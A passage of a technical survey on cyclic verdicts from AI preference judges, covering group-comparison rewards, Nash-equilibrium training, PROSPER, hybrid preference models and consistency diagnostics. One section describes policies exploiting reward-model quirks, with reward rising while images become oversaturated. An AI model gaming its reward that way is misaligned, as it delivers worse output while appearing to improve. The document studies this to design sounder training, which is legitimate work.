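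But a lead over win rate doesn't show that removing cycles helps. HodgeRank, a least-squares method explained in a later section, is the better comparison. When it covers every pair in a group, its scores are wins minus losses, divided by the group size, so it leaves all cycles in place and gives A, B and C equal rewards. In groups without cycles, it produces the same advantages as TCR. The two methods therefore differ only in how they treat cyclic groups, and their results differed by 0.4 points, which is well within chance.

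HodgeRank and win rate can differ only in how they treat ties, yet their scores are 0.9 points apart. So most of TCR's lead over win rate in the first experiment may come from ties or from chance. Removing a random arrow from each cycle gave the same score as win rate.

Two of the other baselines are also hard to interpret. The Plackett-Luce model, which is equivalent to Bradley-Terry for pairs, scored 51.5, but it has no finite fit in a group where one answer loses every comparison, so its rewards there depend on when the fitting program stops. Rank Centrality scored only 49.9, but in the published pseudocode its random walk moves from winners to losers, which would give the worst answers the highest rewards. The error may be only in the pseudocode, but until someone checks the actual code, this score is poor evidence against Rank Centrality.

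In a further test, group comparisons outscored a trained reward model. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 when trained using GRPO with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 40 million preference pairs. It scored 52.5 with TCR and 51.9 with win rate, so win rate achieved about three quarters of TCR's lead over the reward model without removing any cycles. The TCR and win-rate runs used GSPO, a related training algorithm, and a judge four times as large as the reward model, so they don't isolate the effect of comparing answers in groups either.

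### Decisive judges are more cyclic

In the experiment with four judge prompts, accuracy also conflicted with consistency. Accuracy is how often Qwen3-32B prefers the good answer to a worse one on RewardBench 2. The last three columns are Arena-Hard scores after training.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Groups with a cycle | Win rate | Elo | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2: long list of criteria, prefer clear winners | 85.7% | 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
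| P3: shorter criteria, ties only in rare cases | 82.0% | 5.7% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| P4: same criteria as P3, tie whenever in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| P5: no criteria list, prefer clear winners | 84.2% | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.6 | 52.9 |

The more accurate prompts also produced more cycles. Liu and colleagues explain that a decisive judge adds more arrows to the graph, both right and wrong, which creates more chances for cycles. P3 and P4 are the most useful pair to compare because they differ mainly in their instructions on ties. Telling the judge to declare a tie when in doubt cut the cycle rate by more than half but also lowered accuracy by five points.

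Part of the loss of accuracy may come from how ties were counted. The paper states in one place that accuracy excludes ties, but its algorithm counts every comparison, so a tie would count as an error. The loss suggests that the algorithm's definition was used, because a judge that picks a winner only when it is confident should be more accurate on the pairs it decides. In that case, P4's judge picked a winner less often, but its picks were not necessarily less accurate.

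A developer who selects judge prompts by their cycle rate would favour those that produce many ties, and a judge that always declared a tie would have a cycle rate of zero. The rate is informative only alongside the share of ties. Accuracy did not predict the results of training either. Win rate and Elo did best with P4, the least accurate prompt, although these differences, too, are about as large as the variation between runs.

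### Designs that compare only some pairs

Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation when groups are large. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, computing rewards for groups of 16 images took 22 seconds per training step with all pairs and 5 seconds with individual scores. Liu and colleagues list Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the leading models trained with pairwise comparisons. The Nemotron reports describe one design that compares all pairs and another that makes fewer comparisons.

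*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) arranges 16 answers in a ring and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of 120. The judge, a trained model, evaluates each pair in both orders. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first answer is far better. If the two helpfulness scores are equal, the program adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first and subtracts the same amount from the second. Since the ranking score is a whole number, this turns every tie into a gap of at least one point. Each answer's reward is then the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

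A ring can almost never reveal a cycle, because the only possible one runs through all 16 answers, and a judge choosing winners at random would produce it about once in 33,000 groups. The order of the answers in the ring also affects the rewards. Four answers can form three different rings, and if the reward were the number of wins, the majority graph in the example would give these results.

| Ring | Wins of A, B, C, D | Highest advantage |
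|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2, 1, 1, 0 | A, +1.41 |
| A, C, B, D | 1, 2, 1, 0 | B, +1.41 |
| A, B, D, C | 1, 1, 2, 0 | C, +1.41 |

Helpfulness scores should weaken this effect, because a judge can give an answer much the same score regardless of what it is compared with. If the scores didn't depend on the opponent at all, only the tie-break could create cycles. Because the ring order is random, its effect also averages out over many groups. A later recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), compares all pairs instead, "to ensure the training signals are of high quality".

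Another design that needs few comparisons compares every answer with one of the group, the pivot. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks the pivot at random, judges each pair in both orders and gives the pivot its average score. This works like a fixed-baseline leaderboard, except that the baseline changes with each group. In the example, with win rates as rewards and A as the pivot, B gets an advantage of −1.18, the lowest of the four, but it would get +0.81 if all pairs were compared.

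*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five tournament formats for training AI agents. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary knockout tournaments were highly sensitive to the initial pairings, because good answers could eliminate each other early. In their solution, the judge first compares every other answer with an anchor, which is the answer the policy writes at temperature 0. The results determine the seeds for a knockout in which the highest seed meets the lowest. They report that this method estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs, while the number of comparisons grows only linearly with group size.

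Seeding can't settle a cycle, though. In the example, A wins the knockout if the anchor is A or B, and B wins if the anchor is C or D. The format's accuracy is also measured against win counts from a full round robin. Agreement shows that the knockout approximates those counts well, but the counts themselves give A, B and C equal rewards.

*ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same kind of tournament and converts places into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. In a group of four, the advantages are then always +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the judge's preferences were clear, random or cyclic.

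All-pairs comparison isn't necessarily the best training signal. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, a model trained with all-pairs comparison scored 46.25 after one pass through the data, while one trained with a tournament of two answers per match scored 52.28. After the second pass, the scores were 50.57 for all pairs and 55.04 for a similar tournament. The study doesn't separate the effect of cycles from other differences between the formats, but its results are evidence against the assumption that rewards closer to the full win count always train better models.

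Some developers change the judge instead. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains its pairwise reward model to give symmetric verdicts when the two answers swap places. This should reduce position bias and the cycles it causes.

### How training amplifies small differences

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives small reward differences the same weight as large ones. In a group of two answers with unequal rewards, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that training on groups of two depends only on which answer has the higher reward.

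When a reward model gives similar images almost the same score, dividing by the small standard deviation turns trivial gaps into large advantages, and the policy learns to exploit the reward model's quirks. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". In one of their runs, the reward kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about agents. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and noise makes up a growing part of the normalised reward.

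Both papers recommend pairwise comparisons as the remedy, because win rates spread out between 0 and 1 even when the answers are close. That is true only if the verdicts are nearly transitive. In a group of n answers with c circular triads and no ties, the formula for counting triads implies that the variance of the win counts is

(n² − 1)/12 − 2c/n.

In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation of the win counts is 2.29 if the verdicts are transitive but only 0.5 if they contain as many cycles as possible, because four answers then have four wins and four have three. Normalisation turns this difference of one win into advantages of +1 and −1. Cycles therefore reintroduce the compressed rewards that pairwise comparison was meant to avoid.

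The problem grows as training removes bad answers. In the four-answer example, D accounts for most of the variation in reward, so the differences among A, B and C are modest after normalisation. Once the policy stops producing answers like D, a group may contain only A, B and C. The advantages computed from the same cycle then differ greatly between methods.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
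| wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wins minus losses after dropping C over A | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Elo, with repeated passes in the order A–B, B–C, C–A | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to all four answers | −0.4 | +1.4 | −1.0 |

Counting wins is the only one of these methods that doesn't push the policy towards or away from any answer. Dropping a verdict creates a clear winner and a clear loser in a group that had no best answer. The rewards in the Elo row come from a gap of only 17 points, which is due to the order in which the verdicts were processed. The reward model pushes the policy towards B and away from A, even though the judge prefers A to B.

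Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* also describes, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Small gaps between a reward model's scores then stay small, and groups with many cycles have less influence under win counting. Dr. GRPO doesn't solve the problem for dropped arrows, because those rewards still differ by a whole win.

Even without a tie-break, the answer with the highest reward can keep changing when rewards are based on current win rates. If the policy produces A, B and C equally often, A has the highest average win rate, at 53%, so the policy shifts towards A. Once most answers are A, C earns the highest reward because it beats A 60% of the time. When C becomes common, B does best, and then A again. The average win rate in every group is 50%, so the reward curve stays flat while the policy moves around the cycle. For a related reason, *Tournament-GRPO* warns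 that a tournament reward can't show whether training has converged, since the opponents change along with the policy. Game-based objectives, which the next section covers, define a stable target for intransitive preferences.

The most direct evidence on breaking cycles before computing rewards comes from comparing TCR with methods that leave cycles in place, which shows at most a small effect after training on 1,000 requests. Indirect evidence from Wang and colleagues suggests that win-rate rewards tolerate random cycles well. They reversed 10% of verdicts at random during training, which would make about five of the 56 triples in a group of eight circular if the original verdicts were transitive. The score on their image benchmark fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 from training on individual scores.

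Neither experiment tests cycles that recur in the same direction, or a tie-break that always favours the same kind of answer. A test could train two policies on the same verdicts, breaking cycles at random for the first and always in favour of the longer answer for the second. If the second policy's answers grew longer than the first's, the tie-break would have introduced a preference for length that was not in the judge's verdicts.

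## Training objectives that do not need a single ranking

A single reward per answer always favours one of A, B and C over the others or treats them as equal. Some training methods instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even when the verdicts are cyclic, but it may have to choose randomly among several answers.

### A policy that no other policy beats

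Suppose two players each choose a policy, write an answer to the same prompt and let the judge pick the winner. If P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′, the target is the policy whose worst result is as good as possible:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) studied this rule for elections. Its solution, called the minimax winner or von Neumann winner, is a Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning neither player can gain by switching to another policy.

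Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The game is symmetric, so the second player can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to at most 1 − v. These two bounds are equal by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, so v = 1 − v = 1/2. This result holds even when the verdicts are intransitive.

In the four-answer example, the solution is to give A 40% of the time, B 20%, C 40% and D never. The table compares each answer with this mixture.

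| Answer | Calculation | Win rate against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% | 50% |
| B | 0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% | 50% |
| C | 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% | 50% |
| D | 0.4 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% | 24% |

Any other policy is some mixture of these four answers, so it can't win more than 50% either. A policy that always gives the same answer does worse, because some other answer beats it at least 60% of the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures how far a policy is from equilibrium by how much the best opponent's win rate against it exceeds one half, adjusted for a penalty described below. Without the penalty, that gap is 0.2 for a policy that always answers B, the answer Bradley-Terry ranks first.

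B gets the smallest positive weight because, in a cycle of three, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The weights of A and C come from 70% majorities, while B's comes from C's 60% majority over A. B's 90 wins over D no longer count because D isn't in the mixture.

The weights don't measure quality. If C beat A 70% of the time instead of 60%, all three weights would become one third, and C's weight would fall because C won more often.

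Adding a copy of A, which changed the Bradley-Terry ranking, would only split A's 40% of the mixture between the two copies. But the mixture can change a lot when a close majority flips. If C beat A by 51 to 49, A and C would get 49% each and B 2%. If two of those 100 verdicts went to A instead, A would beat every other answer and get 100%.

### Nash learning and self-play

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed this equilibrium as a training target for language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying the learning problem earlier that year. Instead of a reward model, Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one a person would prefer. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score each answer separately.

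They illustrate the benefit with three groups of raters whose pooled preferences form a cycle. If the groups are almost equal in size, a small change in their sizes makes a reward model switch from one answer to another, while the equilibrium still gives each answer about a third of the time. The equilibrium is stable in this example because every majority is about two to one. It can jump when a majority is close to even, as the case of A and C shows.

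Their full objective also penalises policies for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the model before this training:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This version has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium of economics. It also makes the jumps less abrupt, but somewhat weakens the guarantee. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each of the four answers equally often, the equilibrium is about 41% A, 27% B, 29% C and 2% D. A policy that always answered A would beat it 53% of the time.

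*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single policy can find an equilibrium by playing against itself. This avoids training two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Because the game is symmetric, two identical learners that start from the same policy would receive the same feedback and stay identical, so the second is unnecessary. The policy writes several outputs, and each output's reward is its win rate against the others, as in the group comparisons described earlier.

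Their guarantee applies only to the average of all the policies produced during training, because the latest policy can keep moving around the cycle. In the example, suppose the policy starts with a third each of A, B and C and learns in very small steps. A's share then swings between about 26% and 55% indefinitely, while its average over time approaches 40%.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on continuous control tasks, not on language models. When they created intransitive preferences by pooling groups of raters, self-play consistently found the minimax winner, whereas training with a reward model always produced a deterministic policy.

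Storing every past version of a large language model is impractical, so Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium. Each step has two parts:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model, by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their probabilities.
2. Starting from this blend, raise the probability of each answer according to how often it beats answers drawn from the blend.

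Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models with Nash-MD and had PaLM 2 Large compare 14 models in pairs. The best Nash-MD model beat the model trained with a reward model 59.8% of the time and the plain self-play model 59.2% of the time. They caution that the comparison with reward-model training isn't fully fair, since the two methods learn from different models of preference, and that they didn't aim to show which method is better.

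The same Nash-MD model beat all 13 others, so PaLM 2's preferences had a clear winner. Lower down, plain self-play, another Nash-MD model and the reward-model baseline formed a cycle, but its largest majority was 51.1%. The results therefore show that the method can train a good summariser, but not that it handles cycles better.

### PROSPER and the weakest criterion

If a judge's cycles come from conflicting criteria, it may help to keep the criteria separate. But the minimax theorem no longer applies if a policy has to do well on all of them. Suppose answer X always beats answer Y on accuracy, Y always beats X on brevity, and a policy's score is its win rate on its worse criterion. If the policy must commit first, it does best by giving each answer half the time, but an opponent that always gives X then limits it to 25% on accuracy. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy it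 and get 50% on both criteria. The result depends on who commits first, so the guarantee for ordinary self-play fails.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different target in *Back to Blackwell*, which they call the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. For each prompt, an adversary picks both the criterion and the opponent that are worst for the policy, but it pays a penalty, with strength β, for moving the opponent away from the reference model. Their algorithm, PROSPER, reduces this to training one policy:

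1. For a given criterion, the worst opponent has an exact formula. It is the reference model with more weight on the answers that the policy beats least often.
2. The worst mixture of criteria is always a single criterion, so the program scores each one and takes the lowest.
3. The program updates the policy to do better against that opponent on that criterion.

The training target depends on the penalty's strength, β. Suppose there is one criterion and the reference model gives A, B, C and D equally often. A very large β then fixes the opponent at the reference model, so the target is to always answer B, as it would be under Bradley-Terry. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the mixture of A, B and C.

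Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on user requests, each with its own checklist written by a larger model. Qwen3-14B judged pairs of answers on each checklist item, five times in each presentation order. The main baseline, RLCF, scores answers one at a time and combines the item scores using weights from a language model. One reduced version of PROSPER uses a single overall verdict instead of separate checklist items, and another uses the reference model instead of the adversarial opponent. GPT-5 mini judged the answers on the benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

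| Training | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 42.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 12.8 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 | 22.9 | 7.4 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 33.6 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 |

PROSPER's lead over RLCF is partly due to a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented RLCF with their own optimiser, and that version scored 17.2 on AlpacaEval at 7B. The checkpoint that RLCF's developers released scored 28.1, which cuts the lead from 20 points to under 10.

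The fixed-opponent version tests whether the game itself helps, because win rates against a fixed opponent can't represent a cycle. Full PROSPER scores 0.9 to 4.0 points higher than this version in all four columns. This is modest evidence for the adversarial opponent, since the scores have no error bars and three of the four gaps are below two points. Separating the criteria helped a great deal at 3B but slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score at 7B.

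Training on the weakest criterion can also mean training on noise. If the judge's verdicts on one checklist item are random, every policy scores about 50% on it, so that item becomes the weakest once the policy does better on the others. PROSPER reduces this risk by using only the pairs of answers with the largest differences in their training signal. The judging is also slow. For each model, one pass through the data took about 50 hours of judging on 16 H100 processors, compared with two hours for writing the answers.

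### Separate transitive and cyclic parts

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep one overall preference but model it as the sum of two parts. For answers i and j, their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model predicts the log-odds that i wins as

(rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The first part is a Bradley-Terry score difference. In the second part, v is a list of numbers for each answer, and the matrix W makes the term change sign when i and j are swapped. With two numbers per answer, each answer can be drawn as an arrow on a circle, and it beats the answers less than half a turn ahead of it. Three answers whose arrows are a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. In the four-answer example, A's log-odds over B are 0.85, but the least-squares scores given earlier predict −0.28, so the second part would have to add 1.13.

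The General Preference Model (GPM), an earlier method, uses only the second part. With two numbers per answer, it can't represent a cycle together with an answer that beats every member of it, because the members would all have to lie within the same half-turn, where they can't form a cycle. For the same reason, it can't represent the example, where D loses to all three members of the cycle.

Four numbers per answer are enough to represent a dominant answer above a cycle, as a construction by Huang and colleagues shows. They also claim that, for any fixed vector size, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant answer. But their proof fixes the vectors of the answers in the cycle in advance, and their own construction handles the same kind of cycle. They show that the hybrid model is a special case of a larger GPM, so its advantage must be that it learns such patterns more easily. In tests on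 artificial cycles with a dominant answer, it learned faster and more accurately than a GPM with four numbers per answer.

The benefit is smaller on real data. Huang and colleagues trained each model on the Skywork preference collection and tested it on RewardBench 2. With Gemma-2B as the base, the best average accuracy was 57.6% for the hybrid, 56.4% for GPM and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. They emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but it beats the best baseline by only one question with either base model, given that these scores move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies 102 questions.

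The two parts can also overlap, because the second is purely cyclic only if the arrows average to zero. In one trained model, the arrows averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the second part included some of the transitive preference. Its size therefore doesn't measure how cyclic the data are.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, through three rounds of self-play on UltraFeedback prompts, with five answers per prompt. The trained preference model was the judge. They compared standard self-play (SPPO) with their version (DSPPO), which multiplies the transitive part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t in round t. The table gives the policy's scores after the third round, with AlpacaEval scores adjusted for length.

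| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval, Gemma judge | Arena-Hard, Gemma judge | AlpacaEval, Llama judge | Arena-Hard, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 29.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 43.7 |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| hybrid, SPPO | 43.0 | 43.6 | 40.6 | 44.6 |
| hybrid, DSPPO | 44.8 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 44.7 |

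With the small Gemma judge, the hybrid with DSPPO scored about five points higher than Bradley-Terry. With the more accurate Llama judge, the gain shrank to about one point, and the policy scored 7.86 on MT-Bench, below the starting model's 8.07. With the Gemma judge and a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, the AlpacaEval score was 52.2, versus 48.8 for Bradley-Terry.

DSPPO also gives little weight to the cyclic part. With λ = 1, the cyclic part's weight is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the transitive part's weight is 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The proof that DSPPO approaches the equilibrium of the full preferences applies over many rounds, but the experiment stopped after three. Reversing the emphasis, with λ = −1, lowered the AlpacaEval score with the Llama judge from 41.9 to 38.7. The best results came from a schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight than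 the model learned for it.

### When a mixture is the better target

The case for an equilibrium is strongest when a cycle reflects a real conflict. If A is the most accurate answer, B the clearest and C the shortest, the mixture keeps all three. Swamy and colleagues also emphasise the equilibrium's consistency. If two groups of raters have the same minimax winner, pooling their preferences doesn't change it.

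A mixture still doesn't combine the strengths of its answers, because each user gets only one of them, and someone who needs accuracy may get the short answer. If the policy learns to write an answer that beats A, B and C, the equilibrium moves to that answer. Until then, a policy that asks users what they need could serve them better than one that chooses at random.

If the cycle comes from a judging error, the equilibrium preserves that error. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, but the judge consistently and wrongly prefers C to A. The mixture then gives C, the worst answer, 40% of the time and B only 20%. The Kemeny ranking would discard the wrong verdict and put A first. A developer should therefore repeat the comparisons, as described for sorting, before training a policy to preserve a cycle.

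The benchmark gains don't show whether equilibrium training helps by handling real conflicts, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a fixed baseline, and against a fixed opponent a mixture of answers can never do better than the best answer in it. A more direct test would have people compare the results of equilibrium training and scalar-reward training, separately on prompts with and without repeatable cycles. If handling real conflicts is what helps, the gain should be concentrated on the cyclic prompts.

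An equilibrium is also of little use for a leaderboard. Every model outside the mixture gets zero weight, so one that narrowly misses it ties with the worst model. The weights within the mixture can't serve as a ranking either, because a model's weight can fall when it wins more often.

Users may also notice the mixing. In the example, two people who ask the same question get different answers 64% of the time. That matters little if the answers differ only in style, but more if they give different advice. A developer could lower the temperature to make the output more consistent, but this concentrates the policy on its most probable answers and removes the mixture's protection. If only A remained, C would beat it 60% of the time.

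## Testing whether a single score represents the verdicts

A leaderboard or a scalar reward needs one number per answer, and the methods that compute these numbers will produce them even when the verdicts don't fit a single score. A developer can check the fit in four ways: measure how cyclic the verdicts are, compare the fitted scores with the win rates, test whether small changes to the data change the ranking, and compare the judge with human labels or known answers. Each check can find faults that the others miss.

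### The coefficient of consistency

A count of circular triads means little without the number that would have been possible. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, therefore rescales the count. If a pass contains T circular triads,

ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ,

where Tₘₐₓ is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. A transitive pass has ζ = 1, and a pass with as many circular triads as possible has ζ = 0. Four answers can form at most two, and the majorities in the four-answer example form one, so ζ = 0.5.

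A judge that picks winners at random also averages a ζ of 0.5 with four answers. Random choices make a quarter of all triples circular, so the average ζ for n answers is 3/(n + 2) when n is even and 3/(n + 1) when n is odd. This average is 0.3 for eight answers and about 0.14 for twenty, so values from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. A high ζ is also weak evidence of consistency in a small pool. A random judge reaches a perfect 1 in 37.5% of passes with four answers, and that rate falls below 5% only with six or more answers.

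For odd n, the formula for counting triads implies that ζ equals the variance of the answers' win counts divided by the largest variance possible. For even n, the relation is almost the same. A low ζ therefore means the win counts are close together. This happens if the answers are equally good and the judge guesses, or if the judge applies conflicting criteria, and we can't tell from ζ which is the case.

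When the judge has compared only some of the pairs, Pokharel and colleagues estimate ζ from the triples in which it has compared all three pairs. They take the share of these triples that is circular, multiply it by the number of all triples divided by Tₘₐₓ, and subtract the result from 1. If the program selects each pair with probability 0.4, 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the triples are complete, but 100 answers still give about 10,000 complete triples.

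The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a small pool. Suppose one of the six pairs in the example is missing. If it is one of the three pairs in the cycle, neither of the two complete triples is circular and the estimate is 1. If it is one of D's pairs, one of the complete triples is circular and the estimate is 0. The method requires the program to choose pairs without regard to the results, so it fails for verdicts from a merge sort or quicksort, which can never contain a cycle, and for leaderboards that mostly compare closely rated models.

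### The size of the cyclic component

Like a Copeland score, the coefficient ignores the size of each majority. The Hodge decomposition uses the margins instead and splits them into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic component that they can't. With the win rate minus one half as the margin, and every pair compared equally often, it takes three steps:

1. Add up each answer's margins and divide by the number of answers. This gives the least-squares scores, which are also the scores that HodgeRank returns.
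2. For each pair, subtract one score from the other. These differences are the score part.
3. Subtract the score part from the margins. What remains is the cyclic component.

In the example, the scores are 0.0625 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.2125 for D.

| Pair | Margin | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +0.20 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| B over C | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
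| A over C | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.11 |
| A over D | +0.15 | +0.28 | −0.13 |
| B over D | +0.40 | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| C over D | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.04 |

The squared values in the last column add up to 0.116 and the squared margins add up to 0.363, so the cyclic share is 0.116/0.363, or about 32%. Each answer's gains and losses in the cyclic component cancel, so it can't be detected from win totals.

Much of the cyclic component comes from A, B and D, even though their majorities agree with the ranking A, B, D and so don't form a cycle. Scores can reproduce the margins around a triple only if those margins, added with their signs, sum to zero. The sum is 0.50 for A, B and C, 0.45 for A, B and D, 0.10 for B, C and D, and 0.05 for A, C and D. When all pairs are compared, the squares of these sums, divided by the number of answers, add up to the same 0.116. A, B and D account for 44% of that total.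 "Cyclic" here refers to margins that don't sum to zero around a loop, whether or not the majorities form a cycle.

The cyclic share also depends on the scale. Okahara and colleagues decompose log-odds, the natural scale for Bradley-Terry. On this scale the share in the example is 30%, and A, B and D contribute more to it than the actual cycle does.

With a single pass, each margin can only be a win or a loss, so even transitive verdicts on n answers have a cyclic share of (n − 2)/(3n), which is 17% for four answers and 30% for twenty. This happens because A over B, B over C and A over C all count as wins of the same size, while scores would make the last one twice as large. Pokharel and colleagues describe ζ as a summary of the cyclic component, with almost none of that component left when ζ is near 1. The second claim is wrong for single passes, though the cyclic share does fall steadily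 as ζ rises.

Random error also inflates the cyclic share. If a judge's true win rates exactly matched the Bradley-Terry fit in the example, the measured cyclic share would still be about 17% with ten comparisons per pair and about 2% with 100. A cyclic share should therefore be reported with the number of comparisons per pair.

If some pairs are missing, the remainder can include a third part, called harmonic, which comes from longer loops that contain no complete triple. In the simplest case, four answers A, B, C and D are compared in a ring. The margins around this ring add up to 0.55, so no scores fit them, even though no triple has all three of its pairs compared.

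### How far Bradley-Terry scores miss the win rates

The deviance measures how poorly the Bradley-Terry model fits, taking random error into account. It is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the verdicts under the observed win rates and under the fitted ones. If the model is true and every pair has enough comparisons, the deviance approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of compared pairs minus the n − 1 free scores. The example has six pairs and three free scores, so it has three degrees of freedom, and a deviance above 7.8 rejects the model at the 5% level.

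With 100 comparisons per pair, the deviance is about 54, far too large to be due to chance. With ten per pair at the same win rates, it is about 5.4, and the test does not detect the misfit. Detecting a misfit of this size 80% of the time would take about 20 comparisons per pair. A test that finds no misfit is therefore reassuring only if it had a good chance of finding one. With very many comparisons, even a trivial misfit becomes significant, so the cyclic share is then a better guide than significance to whether the misfit matters.

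Misfit and cycles also do not always occur together. If, as before, 11 of C's 60 wins over A go to A instead, A becomes the Condorcet winner.

| Data | ζ of the majorities | Cyclic share | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons per pair | 0.5 | 32% | 54 |
| the same, but A beats C by 51 to 49 | 1 | 28% | 46 |
| 10 comparisons per pair, original win rates | 0.5 | 32% | 5.4 |

The change raises ζ from its chance level to its maximum, but the single score still fits almost as badly as before. In the original data, there is some doubt about whether the cycle is real, because it rests on a 60 to 40 majority, but there is no doubt that the single score fits badly.

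The residual for each pair, which is the gap between observed and fitted wins divided by its standard error under the model, shows where the fit fails. It is +4.8 for A against B, −3.1 for A against D, +2.9 for B against C, and below 2.5 in absolute value for the other three pairs. Given these residuals, a developer would recheck the verdicts between A and B first and would not quote the model's 46% as A's chance of beating B.

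The developer can also test how well the scores predict verdicts that weren't used to fit them. The developer fits the scores to part of the data and computes their loss, the average negative log-likelihood, on the rest, then repeats this using each pair's raw win rate as the prediction. If the scores predict worse, they lose information that the win rates contain. In the example, with 50 comparisons per pair for fitting and 50 for testing, the scores' loss would be about 0.04 per verdict higher than the win rates' loss.

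Huang, Sun and Yang combined four such diagnostics in their experiment on filtering out prompts with many cycles. A category of prompts gets a warning for each of these results:

- **Deviance.** It is significant at 5% and at least 1.5 times its degrees of freedom.
- **Residuals.** The largest is at least 3, or more than a tenth of the pairs exceed 2.
- **Cyclic share.** It is at least 20%.
- **Held-out loss.** The scores' loss exceeds that of the raw win rates by at least 0.02.

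Two or more warnings mean the model is "likely" misspecified, and one means it is "possibly" misspecified. The table shows how many of the eight prompt categories had each outcome. The last column is the held-out loss of the scores minus that of the raw win rates.

| Judge | Graphs used per category | Likely | Possible | No warning | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | all 50 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.001 |
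| GPT-5 | 25 with the fewest cycles | 0 | 3 | 5 | −0.007 |
| GPT-5 | 2 per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | −0.007 |
| Prometheus | all 50 | 0 | 3 | 5 | −0.003 |
| Prometheus | 25 with the fewest cycles | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.004 |
| Prometheus | 2 per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | −0.005 |

Huang, Sun and Yang conclude that filtering makes the data more compatible with a single score. But filtering removes at least half the data, and a smaller sample produces fewer warnings for the same misfit, as the drop from 54 to 5.4 illustrates. A fair test would compare the 25 graphs with the fewest cycles to 25 chosen at random. Even then, some of the improvement in consistency would come from the filter selecting graphs for their consistency.

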